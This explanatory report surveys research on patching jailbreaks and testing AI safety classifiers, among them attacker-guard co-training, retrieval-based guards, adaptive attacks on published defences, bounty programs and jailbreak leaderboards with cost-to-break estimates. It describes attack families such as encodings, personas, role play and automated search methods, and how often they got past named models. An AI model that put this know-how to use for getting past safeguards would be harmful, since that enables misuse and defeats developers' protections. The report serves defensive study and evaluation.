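In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker and a guard against each other. They kept whole families of attack out of the guard's training and took more care to ensure that nothing similar remained in it.

The attacker starts with 50 jailbreak strategies and expands the set to 200 by collecting more from public sources and by altering and combining those it has. It adds only strategies that differ enough from the others and work at least 80% of the time on a small test model.

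The guard starts as Qwen3Guard, an openly available guard model, and trains for 20 rounds of 500 prompts each. In every round, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests, trying up to 20 times on each request until the guard mislabels it. The guard then trains on these disguised requests and the originals. Only 50 of the 500 prompts in a round are harmful, so the full training uses about 1,000 harmful prompts, as many as Peng and colleagues generated for each strategy.

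To test unfamiliar attacks, Qi and colleagues kept some attack families out of training that differed in how the attack works, not just in its wording. They combined 30 strategies from these families with 100 harmful requests, also kept out of training, and removed near-duplicates with a similarity filter and by hand. The guard saved when the pool held 50 strategies let 54% of the prompts through, and the one saved at 200 strategies let 26% through.

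This generalization to new strategies is real but much weaker than generalization to variants. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, patching from one example of each strategy cut the success rate of variants more than 15-fold, while quadrupling the number of strategies here cut the success rate of unseen families about twofold. The comparison is rough because the guards and attacks differ. If each such prompt had an independent 26% chance of getting past the guard, an attacker who tried ten would get at least one through about 95% of the time, though the main model might still refuse to answer.

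Training against a wider variety of attacks improved the guard. A guard trained just as long against a fixed pool of 50 strategies still let 49% of the unfamiliar prompts through. Another version used an expanding pool but gave the attacker no feedback from the current guard, and it let 38% through. So a developer who collects a few examples of many jailbreaks should expect more protection against the next one than a developer who collects a thousand examples of one.

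The gains also seem to come slowly. The miss rate fell by about 30% with each of the two doublings from 50 to 200 strategies. If that continued, cutting it from 26% to the 2.4% estimated for variants in Peng and colleagues' experiment would take roughly 18,000 strategies. Two data points are far too few to establish a trend, and the calculation only illustrates how far the guard still had to go.

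A guard can appear to handle new attacks well partly because it blocks anything that looks disguised. Qi and colleagues tested this by removing the disguised harmless requests from a guard's training data. The guard then caught more harmful prompts, but on a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share it let through fell from 80% to 59%. When they removed all the harmless requests from training, the share fell to 25%. Even the guard trained on the full data blocked one in five of these requests, which could frustrate legitimate users such as crime novelists.

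"Unseen" here means excluded from the paper's own training pipeline. Qwen3Guard may have been exposed to similar attacks before that training, in which case the 26% would be too low for a truly new strategy. The test prompts were also the same for every guard, so none were tailored to a particular guard's weaknesses.

Qi and colleagues ran adaptive attacks in a separate test, with up to 60 tries at each request. The attacker with 150 strategies got past the 50-strategy guard 84% of the time. Their finished attacker also succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests against models from two earlier projects, MAGIC and LSA, which had likewise trained an attacker and a defender together. A defence that holds up against the attacker it trained with can evidently fail against a different one. The paper doesn't report testing its own finished guard against another project's attacker.

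### Noticing that a prompt is unfamiliar

To handle new strategies, Yang and colleagues proposed having the guard flag unfamiliar prompts, which it may be able to recognize even if it cannot tell whether they are harmful. The developer could then learn of a new attack from the guard itself, which would shorten the detection lag.

Their guard, AdaptiveGuard, is a version of GPT-2, an old and very small language model with 137 million parameters. It converts each prompt *x* into a list of numbers *f(x)* that represents its content. From its training data it also calculates the average list for safe prompts and the average for unsafe ones. The distance between a prompt and either average is

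*d*(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)],

where *μ* is the average and Σ describes how much the numbers usually vary, and vary together. This is called the Mahalanobis distance. Dividing by the usual variation means that an odd value counts for more in a feature that rarely changes. If the prompt is too far from both averages, the system marks it as unfamiliar and uses it to update a small part of the guard's parameters.

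In tests, the guard detected 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on each new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard, although the slowest case took 38.

The second percentage depends heavily on how many jailbreaks the test contains. If half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, the results imply that the guard wrongly marked about 3.2% of the others. On a live service where one message in a thousand is a jailbreak, the same guard would raise about 33 false alarms for each jailbreak it found. A person could review the marked prompts, but a system that learned from all of them as attacks might start blocking harmless messages, such as those from customers who write in Welsh.

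The result also depends on the initial training, in which Yang and colleagues used a separate set of jailbreaks to teach the guard what unfamiliar input looks like. The more those jailbreaks resembled the test attacks, the weaker the 95.5% is as evidence of how the guard would handle a new strategy. The fast updates show how quickly the guard learns an attack once it has examples of it, but not how well each update works against other attacks.

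### Storing examples instead of retraining

A developer can also leave the guard's parameters unchanged and give it a growing library of attacks to consult. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind with three libraries: about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of the strategies in 30 research papers, and about 900 harmful answers that jailbreaks have produced.

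When a message arrives, the system looks for the stored prompts closest to it in meaning. If none is close enough for the system to block the message, a language model compares the message with the written summaries. Messages that pass go to the main model, and the system compares the answer with the stored harmful answers. If the system catches an attack only at this last stage, it adds the prompt to the library so that the first check can catch it next time.

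The system detected 93.9% of attacks across ten sets aimed at the model ChatGLM3-6B, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4, a newer Meta guard. But the 93.9% is mainly a result for known strategies. The system's stored prompts already included some made with PAIR and with GCG, an attack that appends a computed string of characters to the request, and its written summaries covered these two and at least two more of the tested methods. Even so, it caught only 75.6% of the PAIR prompts.

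Chang and colleagues also tested the system with no external material at the start, letting it learn only from attacks it caught. This experiment is a better guide to fast patching. At first the system detected 3.3% of attacks at the input stage, and after about 90 attack prompts it detected 80.0%. It detected almost all attacks built on a fixed template after a few examples, because these attacks change little from one request to the next. PAIR and TAP, a similar method, remained difficult to detect because both keep rewriting the prompt, so each version differs more from the last and stored examples help less.

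On its own, the system can learn only from the attacks it catches. In a test limited to jailbreaks that got harmful answers from the main model, the input stage missed 13.7%, and the output stage caught 15.9% of those misses. The other 84% of those misses would not enter the library, and the system would keep missing them until someone else reported them.

Chang and colleagues also tested an attacker who replaces words with synonyms until a prompt no longer resembles anything in the library. Of 1,440 jailbreaks, 232 got past the stored prompts, but only 48 also got past the written summaries, and 20 produced a harmful answer. That is 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for the original prompts, apparently because replacing words weakened the jailbreaks themselves. But this was a mild adaptive attack, since it used one method against one part of the defence.

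The library also has drawbacks. The system wrongly blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. At a million harmless messages a day, those rates would mean 16,000 blocked messages instead of 1,000. One blocked request, for a day's itinerary in Rome, resembled a stored "jailbreak" that was only a long trip-planning prompt. The checks also took about seven seconds before the main model began its answer, and nearly four more afterwards.

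### A patch that changes how the model behaves

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) patched the main model without changing its weights. Their patch is a prefix of 50 artificial "words" that the system places before each user's message. Each "word" is a list of numbers that training adjusts until the model behaves as the developer wants. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the prefix adds 0.003% to the number of parameters, so a company could send it to customers as a small file.

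The researchers trained the prefix to make the model imitate a safer one. They first trained it to reproduce the safer model's answers, then to favour the safer answer in pairs containing one from each model. Building a prefix that reduces toxic language took 1.7 hours, including data processing and evaluation. There are few published figures for how long a patch takes to build, and this one is for a small model.

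The patch against harmful requests, a prefix, was trained only on such requests and safe refusals, so the jailbreak test used strategies it hadn't been trained on. Before the patch, three small models gave harmful answers to all 100 test requests under each of three attacks, and with it they gave none.

The test was much easier to withstand than a real attack. It used old templates from the internet, a simplified version of GCG, and PAIR, which had only five tries at each request, compared with 60 in Qi and colleagues' tests. The models had also started out unusually compliant. No successes in 100 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The jailbreak results also don't show how many harmless requests the patched models refused. The test does support the claim that a small patch can restore ordinary refusals and that these extend to some well-known jailbreaks.

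### What later patches can undo

Developers patch the same system repeatedly, and each patch may weaken the previous ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training adjusts the same parameters for every task, and the new examples don't reward the model for keeping its old behaviour. For example, the bookshop's classifier could start letting the librarian through again as it learns to block the taxi driver.

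Arif and colleagues began with a prefix that cut the rate of toxic answers from 100% to 43%. The rate rose to 58% after they trained the same prefix to reduce gender bias, and to 85% after a third round of training on refusing harmful requests. They measured forgetting as a patch's score after later updates minus its score immediately after training, where lower scores are better. Forgetting was therefore 42 percentage points, meaning the two later patches had undone about three quarters of the original improvement.

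Common remedies didn't help much. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, left the toxic rate after the second patch at 58%, the same as without it. When the researchers froze each finished prefix and added a new one beside it, the toxic rate after three patches was 93%. Freezing a prefix didn't preserve its effect, because the new one steered the same model. Averaging the three prefixes into one removed nearly all the protection.

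These patches dealt with different kinds of harm, so the figures don't show how much a guard forgets when it learns one jailbreak after another. Forgetting could be milder there, since every update teaches the same response. Qi and colleagues found that their later guards resisted earlier attackers better than the earlier guards did. Their attacker keeps its old strategies, so each new round of training can include them. Each round also repeats undisguised requests.

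Yang and colleagues report that AdaptiveGuard kept an F1 score of 85% on ordinary safe and unsafe messages, the kind of data it first trained on, and that the score moved by no more than 0.4% as it learned new attacks. (F1 combines how many unsafe prompts a guard catches with how often its warnings are right.) LlamaGuard ended at 80%. Because this score covers only ordinary messages, a guard could keep it and still stop catching the first jailbreak while learning the fifth.

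The table compares the mechanisms. The studies did not test stored material or text rules for forgetting, so those entries are based on how the methods work.

| Mechanism | What it can generalize to | Where it falls short | Effect of later updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts | Prompts close in meaning to a stored one | Attacks that rewrite each prompt extensively | Old entries remain, but accidental matches with harmless requests build up |
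| Written strategy summaries | New wording of a documented method | PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary widely | Old summaries remain |
| Text rules | Text that fits the pattern | New spellings, encodings and formats | Old rules remain, each with its own false positives |
| Retrained guard | Variants, and some new strategies if the training was varied | About a quarter of prompts from unseen families in Qi and colleagues' test | Can lose old protection unless old attacks stay in the training data |
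| Trained prefix | Some well-known jailbreaks outside its training | Newer and more persistent attacks remain untested | Lost most of an earlier improvement after two more patches |

A developer could combine these mechanisms by storing a new jailbreak within minutes, so that the system blocks close copies, and then including it in the next retraining of the guard. The stored copy would also provide some protection if the retrained guard later stopped detecting the attack. None of the five studies tested this sequence.

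### How much depends on the meaning of "unseen"

The studies use similar words for quite different tests. Hawkins and colleagues can call an attack type "novel" even when its close relatives are in the training data. Qi and colleagues use "unseen" for a family of attacks with a different mechanism, which they screened for near-duplicates. Chang and colleagues describe their system as adapting to unseen attacks, but their main test includes many attacks that were already in its library.

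Hawkins and colleagues' results show the difference most clearly because the classifier and the collection of prompts stay the same. The classifier missed 0% to 4% of attacks from types with close relatives and 8% from a type without. The 26% miss rate in Qi and colleagues' study came from a different guard and harder attacks, so it doesn't show that a stricter definition of "unseen" would by itself triple the miss rate. Still, the 26% is a better guide than Hawkins and colleagues' 0% to 8% for a developer who wants to know how a patched system will handle a new strategy.

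Researchers could avoid much of the ambiguity by splitting attacks by date. They would give the defence everything published up to a certain month and test it only on strategies that appeared later, which is the situation a real developer faces. The starting model would also have to predate the cut-off. Chang and colleagues had most of the information needed for such a test, because they recorded the date of every paper in their library. But the newest paper in the library dates from August 2025, while four of the attacks in their main test (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP) date from 2023.

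## Tests with attackers who change tactics after each fix

Most of the laboratory tests so far used attacks that researchers had prepared in advance. A real attacker can see a prompt fail against the patched system and adjust the next one. When researchers allowed this, most of the defences that had looked almost perfect failed. A few commercial systems have held up much better, though experts still break them, sometimes within hours.

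### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

A test on a fixed set of attacks measures what share of them get through, but an attacker only needs to find one that does. Suppose the bookshop tests its patched classifier on a thousand librarian prompts and two of them produce an ending, a success rate of 0.2%. Both mention the weather. A customer who notices this can mention the weather in every later prompt and may succeed almost every time. The 0.2% applies only to people who don't know about this weakness.

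The prompts in a fixed set are also old. They worked on some earlier model when they were published, and developers read those publications too. A newer model may refuse them because its training included them, in which case the low success rate mostly shows that the developer already knew those prompts.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most defences for language models have been tested only weakly. Their designers either reuse a collection of known prompts or run a generic automated attack that uses little computing power and is not adapted to the defence. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and can put substantial resources into beating it. Nasr and colleagues write that, by this standard, testing of these defences is worse than testing for image classifiers was a decade ago.

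### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that a model reads while working for its user.

In every attack, the attacker proposed some prompts, scored how close each came to working, and used the most promising to write the next batch. One version used calculations on the model's internal values to choose better words. Another trained a language model to write attack prompts by rewarding it for success, and a third had a language model repeatedly alter the best prompts found so far. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. For each defence, the team chose the method it expected to work best.

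The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the 12 proved robust. The table gives the results for three defences that work by changing the prompt.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it | Above 95% (search); people found 265 successful attacks |
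| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% (search); people found 178 successful attacks |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that a program has tuned against known attacks | 98% (trained attacker); 96% (internal calculations) |

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

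RPO is the closest of the three to a jailbreak patch. Its designers collected attacks, generated more and tuned the defence until it blocked them, much as a developer would after a jailbreak report. The tuning taught the model to resist those particular attacks, but Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that beat the prompt-based defences and the kinds that beat the same models without those defences.

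They also tested defences that train the model itself on generated attacks, on the theory that training on enough varied attacks will also protect it against unseen ones. Proliferation relies on the same theory. These defences failed too. One of them was Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method that outsiders broke within hours of its release.

The results are limited evidence about commercial products. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also attacked each defence by itself, while large companies combine several, and no one watched for suspicious accounts or repaired the defences during the attacks. The study is a strong reason to distrust a near-zero score on a fixed set of attacks, but a weaker basis for predicting how long a maintained system would resist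 attack.

### People attacking Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested a defence meant for its own products by paying people to attack it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the defence as a pair of safety classifiers, one that checks the user's messages and one that checks the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic's researchers trained both on synthetic examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. If a new threat appears, staff can change the list and generate new training data. The output classifier blocks many common universal jailbreaks, including many-shot, and the input classifier looks for attempts to get around it.

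Anthropic first ran a bounty on a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

The researchers then built a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time on the unprotected model and 4.4% with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary users' messages rose by only 0.38 percentage points. People got further than this fixed set of prompts when Anthropic put the system online for a week in February 2025 and invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

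Those 3,700 hours are a poor measure of how much work the universal jailbreak took, because they include the time of everyone who failed, many of whom may have had little experience. The demonstration lasted a week, so the person who found the jailbreak spent at most about 170 hours on it, and probably far fewer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its classifiers judge the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it, because reading answers in isolation was a weakness of the earlier output classifier. (In the bookshop example, "the gardener" is harmless unless the customer has just asked who committed the murder.) Small classifiers screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to larger ones. Some of the screening applies simple statistical rules to the main model's internal signals. The system costs a fortieth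 as much to run as a single large classifier that reads every exchange in full, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Anthropic reported that the attackers made about 198,000 attempts and found one vulnerability that it rated high-risk.

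This is a strong result, but it doesn't establish that the new system is harder to break than the old one. At the rate of the 2025 demonstration, one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, attackers would still find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The attackers in 2026 may have been more skilled, which would make their failure more impressive. The result also depends on how success is defined. An attack that got full answers to seven of the eight questions would not count here, but it would count under FAR.AI's rule, which sets the bar at three quarters.

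### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to jailbreak the models of most leading developers over the past two years. Its researcher Xander Davies reported in December 2025 that his team had broken every system it had tested, although some had become harder to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he gives the example of models that took about 10 minutes to jailbreak and then, six months later, about seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference for certain kinds of malicious request, which fits those times.

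Davies credits this gain to investment in safeguards. Scores on capability tests account for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, so making a model more capable does not automatically make it harder to jailbreak. He also expects attackers to improve alongside defenders. The seven hours therefore depend on the skill of the institute's staff as well as on the model, and the staff might need less time to jailbreak the same model a year later.

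In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then quickly updated its safeguards several times. The institute was the only outside team that knew the attack well, but it could not check the final version because of a configuration problem in the system it received, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

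OpenAI put more effort into the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-5.6*, the system card describing the model's tests and safeguards, reports that OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of the card by the security vendor Penligent. The jailbroken model could carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and building attacks on them, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI said it had reproduced the specific attacks and taken measures against them.

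As Barton-Cooper and Gleave write, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The institute's rounds suggest that fixing one jailbreak may do little to prevent the next. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds in its earlier work with the institute on biological misuse. If it did the same here, the testers beat each improved version, as the pessimists expect. How long each round took would be more informative than whether the testers succeeded, because a rise from one hour to twenty would still mean that the fixes were working.

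### Combining techniques that are already public

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests attacks that are easier for a developer to prepare for. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks jailbreak methods, taken mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example by placing it inside a document that the model has to complete. Another 21 add something to the prompt, such as a persona or an appeal to authority. The remaining 23 either put the request into another form, such as an encoding, or follow up on the model's first answer. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

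The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) chose by judgement. It first tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It tested combinations that succeeded on at least half the requests in an area on 24 new ones, then tested those that passed this second round on all 72 requests in that area. FAR.AI then applied its three-quarters rule to decide which combinations were universal.

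| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Expert combinations that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert did not design these combinations for any particular model, yet three quarters of them worked on Grok 4.5. The expert's experience raised the success rate about 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini. But the expert did not find new kinds of weakness, since the expert's attacks did best in almost exactly the areas where random ones already did well.

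The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because three automated judges had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. In a check against human labels on 600 answers, the judges missed 24% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successful. Their mistakes are unlikely to explain the zeros, because people read 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second look found no jailbreaks.

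Timm and colleagues didn't use published prompts word for word, because they expected developers to have patched those already and the underlying methods to keep working in new forms. The leaderboard is therefore a good test of whether the methods still work in new forms, but it doesn't measure whether companies patch exact copies. In Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, public methods still worked in hundreds of new combinations, so any patches that SpaceXAI and Google had made against the original prompts had not blocked the methods.

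Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its protection against biological requests without blocking the jailbreak methods, which attackers could still use to ask about explosives. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as before or more.

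The zeros for Claude and GPT may be because Anthropic and OpenAI patched these methods thoroughly, or because their classifiers recognise a harmful answer regardless of the method that produced it and so never needed a patch for each one. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences, beginning with Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent that July. On that account, a few quick patches do not explain the zeros.

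Two tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the kind of attacker matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among the same 1,500 combinations, while the AI Security Institute built one in six hours. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may account for part of the difference. But FAR.AI also left out what it calls dynamic attacks, in which the attacker changes the prompt in response to the system's answers, because they are expensive. It notes that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

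### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It asks developers to prevent people from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks through known or easily found versions of the listed techniques, alone or in combination. FAR.AI chose this standard because other large developers already meet it with publicly described methods. Its recommended methods include filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training the model so that users can't override the developer's instructions. FAR.AI also recommends that developers turn each jailbreak they find into a reusable template, to test later whether an old attack has started working again.

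Timm and colleagues caution that a model that passes the standard may still be vulnerable to techniques outside the list, though one that fails lacks protection that its competitors have. They plan to extend the list as attacks develop.

The standard therefore works best for catching neglect, as with Gemini and Grok. It is less useful for choosing between two models that both pass. Developers can see the list, so they may also train against it, and a pass would then be the same kind of evidence as a low score on any fixed test set. The large number of combinations makes this harder but not impossible. The leaderboard also counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every request would pass.

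### What sustained pressure does to safeguards

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but the news site gives no rates for the effect. The tracker does list the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra it is 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones, and for Google's Gemini 4 Neon it is 5.7% and 6.2%.

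Even a model with a low success rate per attempt is vulnerable to someone who keeps trying. At 1.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 13%. Outsiders have seen larger effects in prompt injection, where ten attempts raise the success rate to about 50%, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which summarises the International AI Safety Report.

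Gray Swan also runs public competitions, and its figures suggest that skill matters even more than persistence. In one set, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308, or 2.8%, succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance, anyone who sent a few hundred would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever did, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but it still looks as if certain people found a method that worked and used it repeatedly. Their success rate must have been well above 2.8%.

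This makes the average per attempt a poor basis for a developer's claims, because the people a developer most needs to stop resemble the quarter who succeeded.

### What cost to break measures

Because any safeguard may eventually fail, several groups now report how much effort it takes to break one. This effort is naturally measured in hours for people and in dollars for automated searches. FAR.AI calculates the dollar cost by multiplying the price of one query by the number of queries needed to test a candidate jailbreak and the number of candidates an attacker must test before finding a universal one.

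Suppose a query costs 5 cents. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and keeps it only if it works on at least half. One candidate in ten passes, and the attacker tests it on 95 more requests to be reasonably sure that it is reliable. Each candidate takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries, or about 88 cents. If one candidate in a hundred is universal, finding one costs about $88 on average. FAR.AI also raises the figure when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, since the attacker then has fewer distinct attacks that work.

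Timm and colleagues estimated the cost for an attacker who screens candidates this way and for one who runs the full test on every candidate.

| Subject | Grok 4.5, screening first | Grok 4.5, full test each time | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
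| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For biological requests the random search found no universal jailbreak on either model.

The widely reported figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini come from a simpler calculation, which divides what FAR.AI spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. By that calculation, a cyber jailbreak for Grok costs $24, against $206 in the table. Both methods are valid, but the figure of more than $14,200 for Claude and GPT comes from the screening method, so it is fairer to compare it with the table. The gap between Claude or GPT and Grok is then roughly 70- to 140-fold, and the gap with Gemini is roughly 24- to 46-fold. FAR.AI's ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting it tried.

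For Claude and GPT the figure is only a lower bound, because the search found no universal jailbreak. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. So the failed search rules out, with 95% confidence, only shares above 0.3%, which is 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues calculate the cost as if the search had found about three universal jailbreaks instead of none, which gives $14,200. The true cost could be slightly or vastly higher, or infinite if none of the combinations is a universal jailbreak. The figure is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok's biological safeguards, so it can't show which is strongest.

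The bound also applies only to this way of searching. If a specialist charged $300 an hour, the six hours the AI Security Institute spent on GPT-5.5 would have cost $1,800. Few attackers could match the institute's staff, who have had two years of practice, but the comparison shows that $14,200 isn't the minimum price for breaking a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, likewise describes the figures as measuring how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools. They exclude the labour of building those tools and the risk of losing an account.

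The cost to break a model can fall even if the developer changes nothing. In the table, screening candidates first makes the same jailbreaks on the same models 5 to 11 times cheaper to find. Queries may also become cheaper, and automated attackers may improve. Someone may publish a working jailbreak, after which finding it costs everyone else almost nothing. A cost figure therefore needs a date and a description of the attacker.

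It also leaves out what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that costs $58 does little harm if it produces only what a search engine would. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating does account for this. According to Tom's Hardware, it gives the most weight to the capability a jailbreak adds beyond whatever else is available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall as other tools improve.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

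Developers can reply that none of these tests contradicts their claims. Anthropic says that full robustness is probably impossible. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told The Spokesman-Review that "determined individuals can bypass" the guardrails, sometimes without much effort. Developers aim to make misuse slower, more difficult and easier to notice, so that fewer people attempt it and fewer succeed. OpenAI argues in its GPT-5.6 system card that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

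This is a reasonable aim, and judged by it the move from 10 minutes to seven hours is real progress. Someone acting on impulse may give up after an hour, and a longer attack gives monitors more to notice. Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a defence isn't secure if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can overcome it. Both positions can be right because they concern different attackers. Seven hours of expert work would deter most individuals but would be a minor obstacle for a state intelligence service.

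One person can find a universal jailbreak and share it with thousands of others. The difficulty of finding one therefore protects a model only until someone makes it public. After that, protection depends on how quickly the developer learns of the jailbreak and fixes it.

Attackers can also move to another company's model. FAR.AI argues that everyone's safety therefore depends on the least protected of the widely available models. That is true for help that any good model can give, such as well-documented chemistry. But if only the most capable models can do a task, and those models are also the best defended, an attacker who switches to an easier target gets a less useful model.

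## Updating safety classifiers in live products

Companies have published little about how they repair safeguards in live products. The fullest account comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company that sells a safety classifier to other businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor has updated the classifier since April 2026.

The classifier is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. It labels a customer's message, alone or with the reply, as harmful or harmless. The researchers, some of whom work for Sangfor, designed both the system and its tests. They have released nine test sets, so outsiders can repeat part of the work.

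### How Sangfor learns of a new threat

Under Sangfor's old routine, security staff found an attack, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled new examples by hand and engineers retrained the guard. Each threat took a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team handled three or four a month.

The new system handles two kinds of failure. One is a jailbreak, in which a familiar harmful request arrives in an unfamiliar form. The other is an ordinarily worded request on a topic the guard never trained on, as when a bank notices that the guard lets through requests for help with gambling. Of the six threats Ming and colleagues describe in detail, three are jailbreak strategies (rewriting a request in classical Chinese, role play, and mathematical notation) and three are topics (help with gambling, dangerous safety advice, and false claims about which country a territory belongs to). Sangfor takes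 its ten categories of harm from the content rules where it operates, so part of this evidence concerns new policy rather than jailbreaks.

Ming and colleagues call the system "self-evolving", but people find the jailbreaks. Staff collect them from client complaints, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums, because new strategies vary too much for reliable automatic detection. For new topics, Sangfor has added a partial alarm that gives each message *x* a novelty score,

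*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*′))],

where *φ*(*x*) is a list of numbers representing the message's meaning and the sum runs over the ten most similar messages *x*′ in the training data. The cosine is 1 when two messages point in the same direction, so a message close to familiar ones scores near zero. The system keeps messages that score above 99% of the training messages and sorts them into groups. Staff review a group once it has at least 30 members.

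By design, about 1% of familiar traffic will also pass the threshold. At a million messages a day, that would be 10,000 messages, so the alarm needs the grouping to be usable. But someone who sends a dozen messages on a new topic will never form a group of 30 unless others write about it too. Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats the alarm found, and they write that customers are the main source of reports about uncovered topics.

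### One round of updating

A round starts when staff confirm a failure and write it up. They describe the strategy or topic, say which cases are harmful and which are harmless, and attach at least 30 examples. For gambling, a text is harmful if it advances gambling, so a betting system counts but a warning about casinos doesn't, even if both use the same words.

Language models then generate about 4,000 samples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new topic, they imitate the examples. For a jailbreak strategy, they work out how it disguises requests and apply the same method to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. This resembles proliferation but draws on many more requests. Sangfor uses three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, partly because each refuses some of the work.

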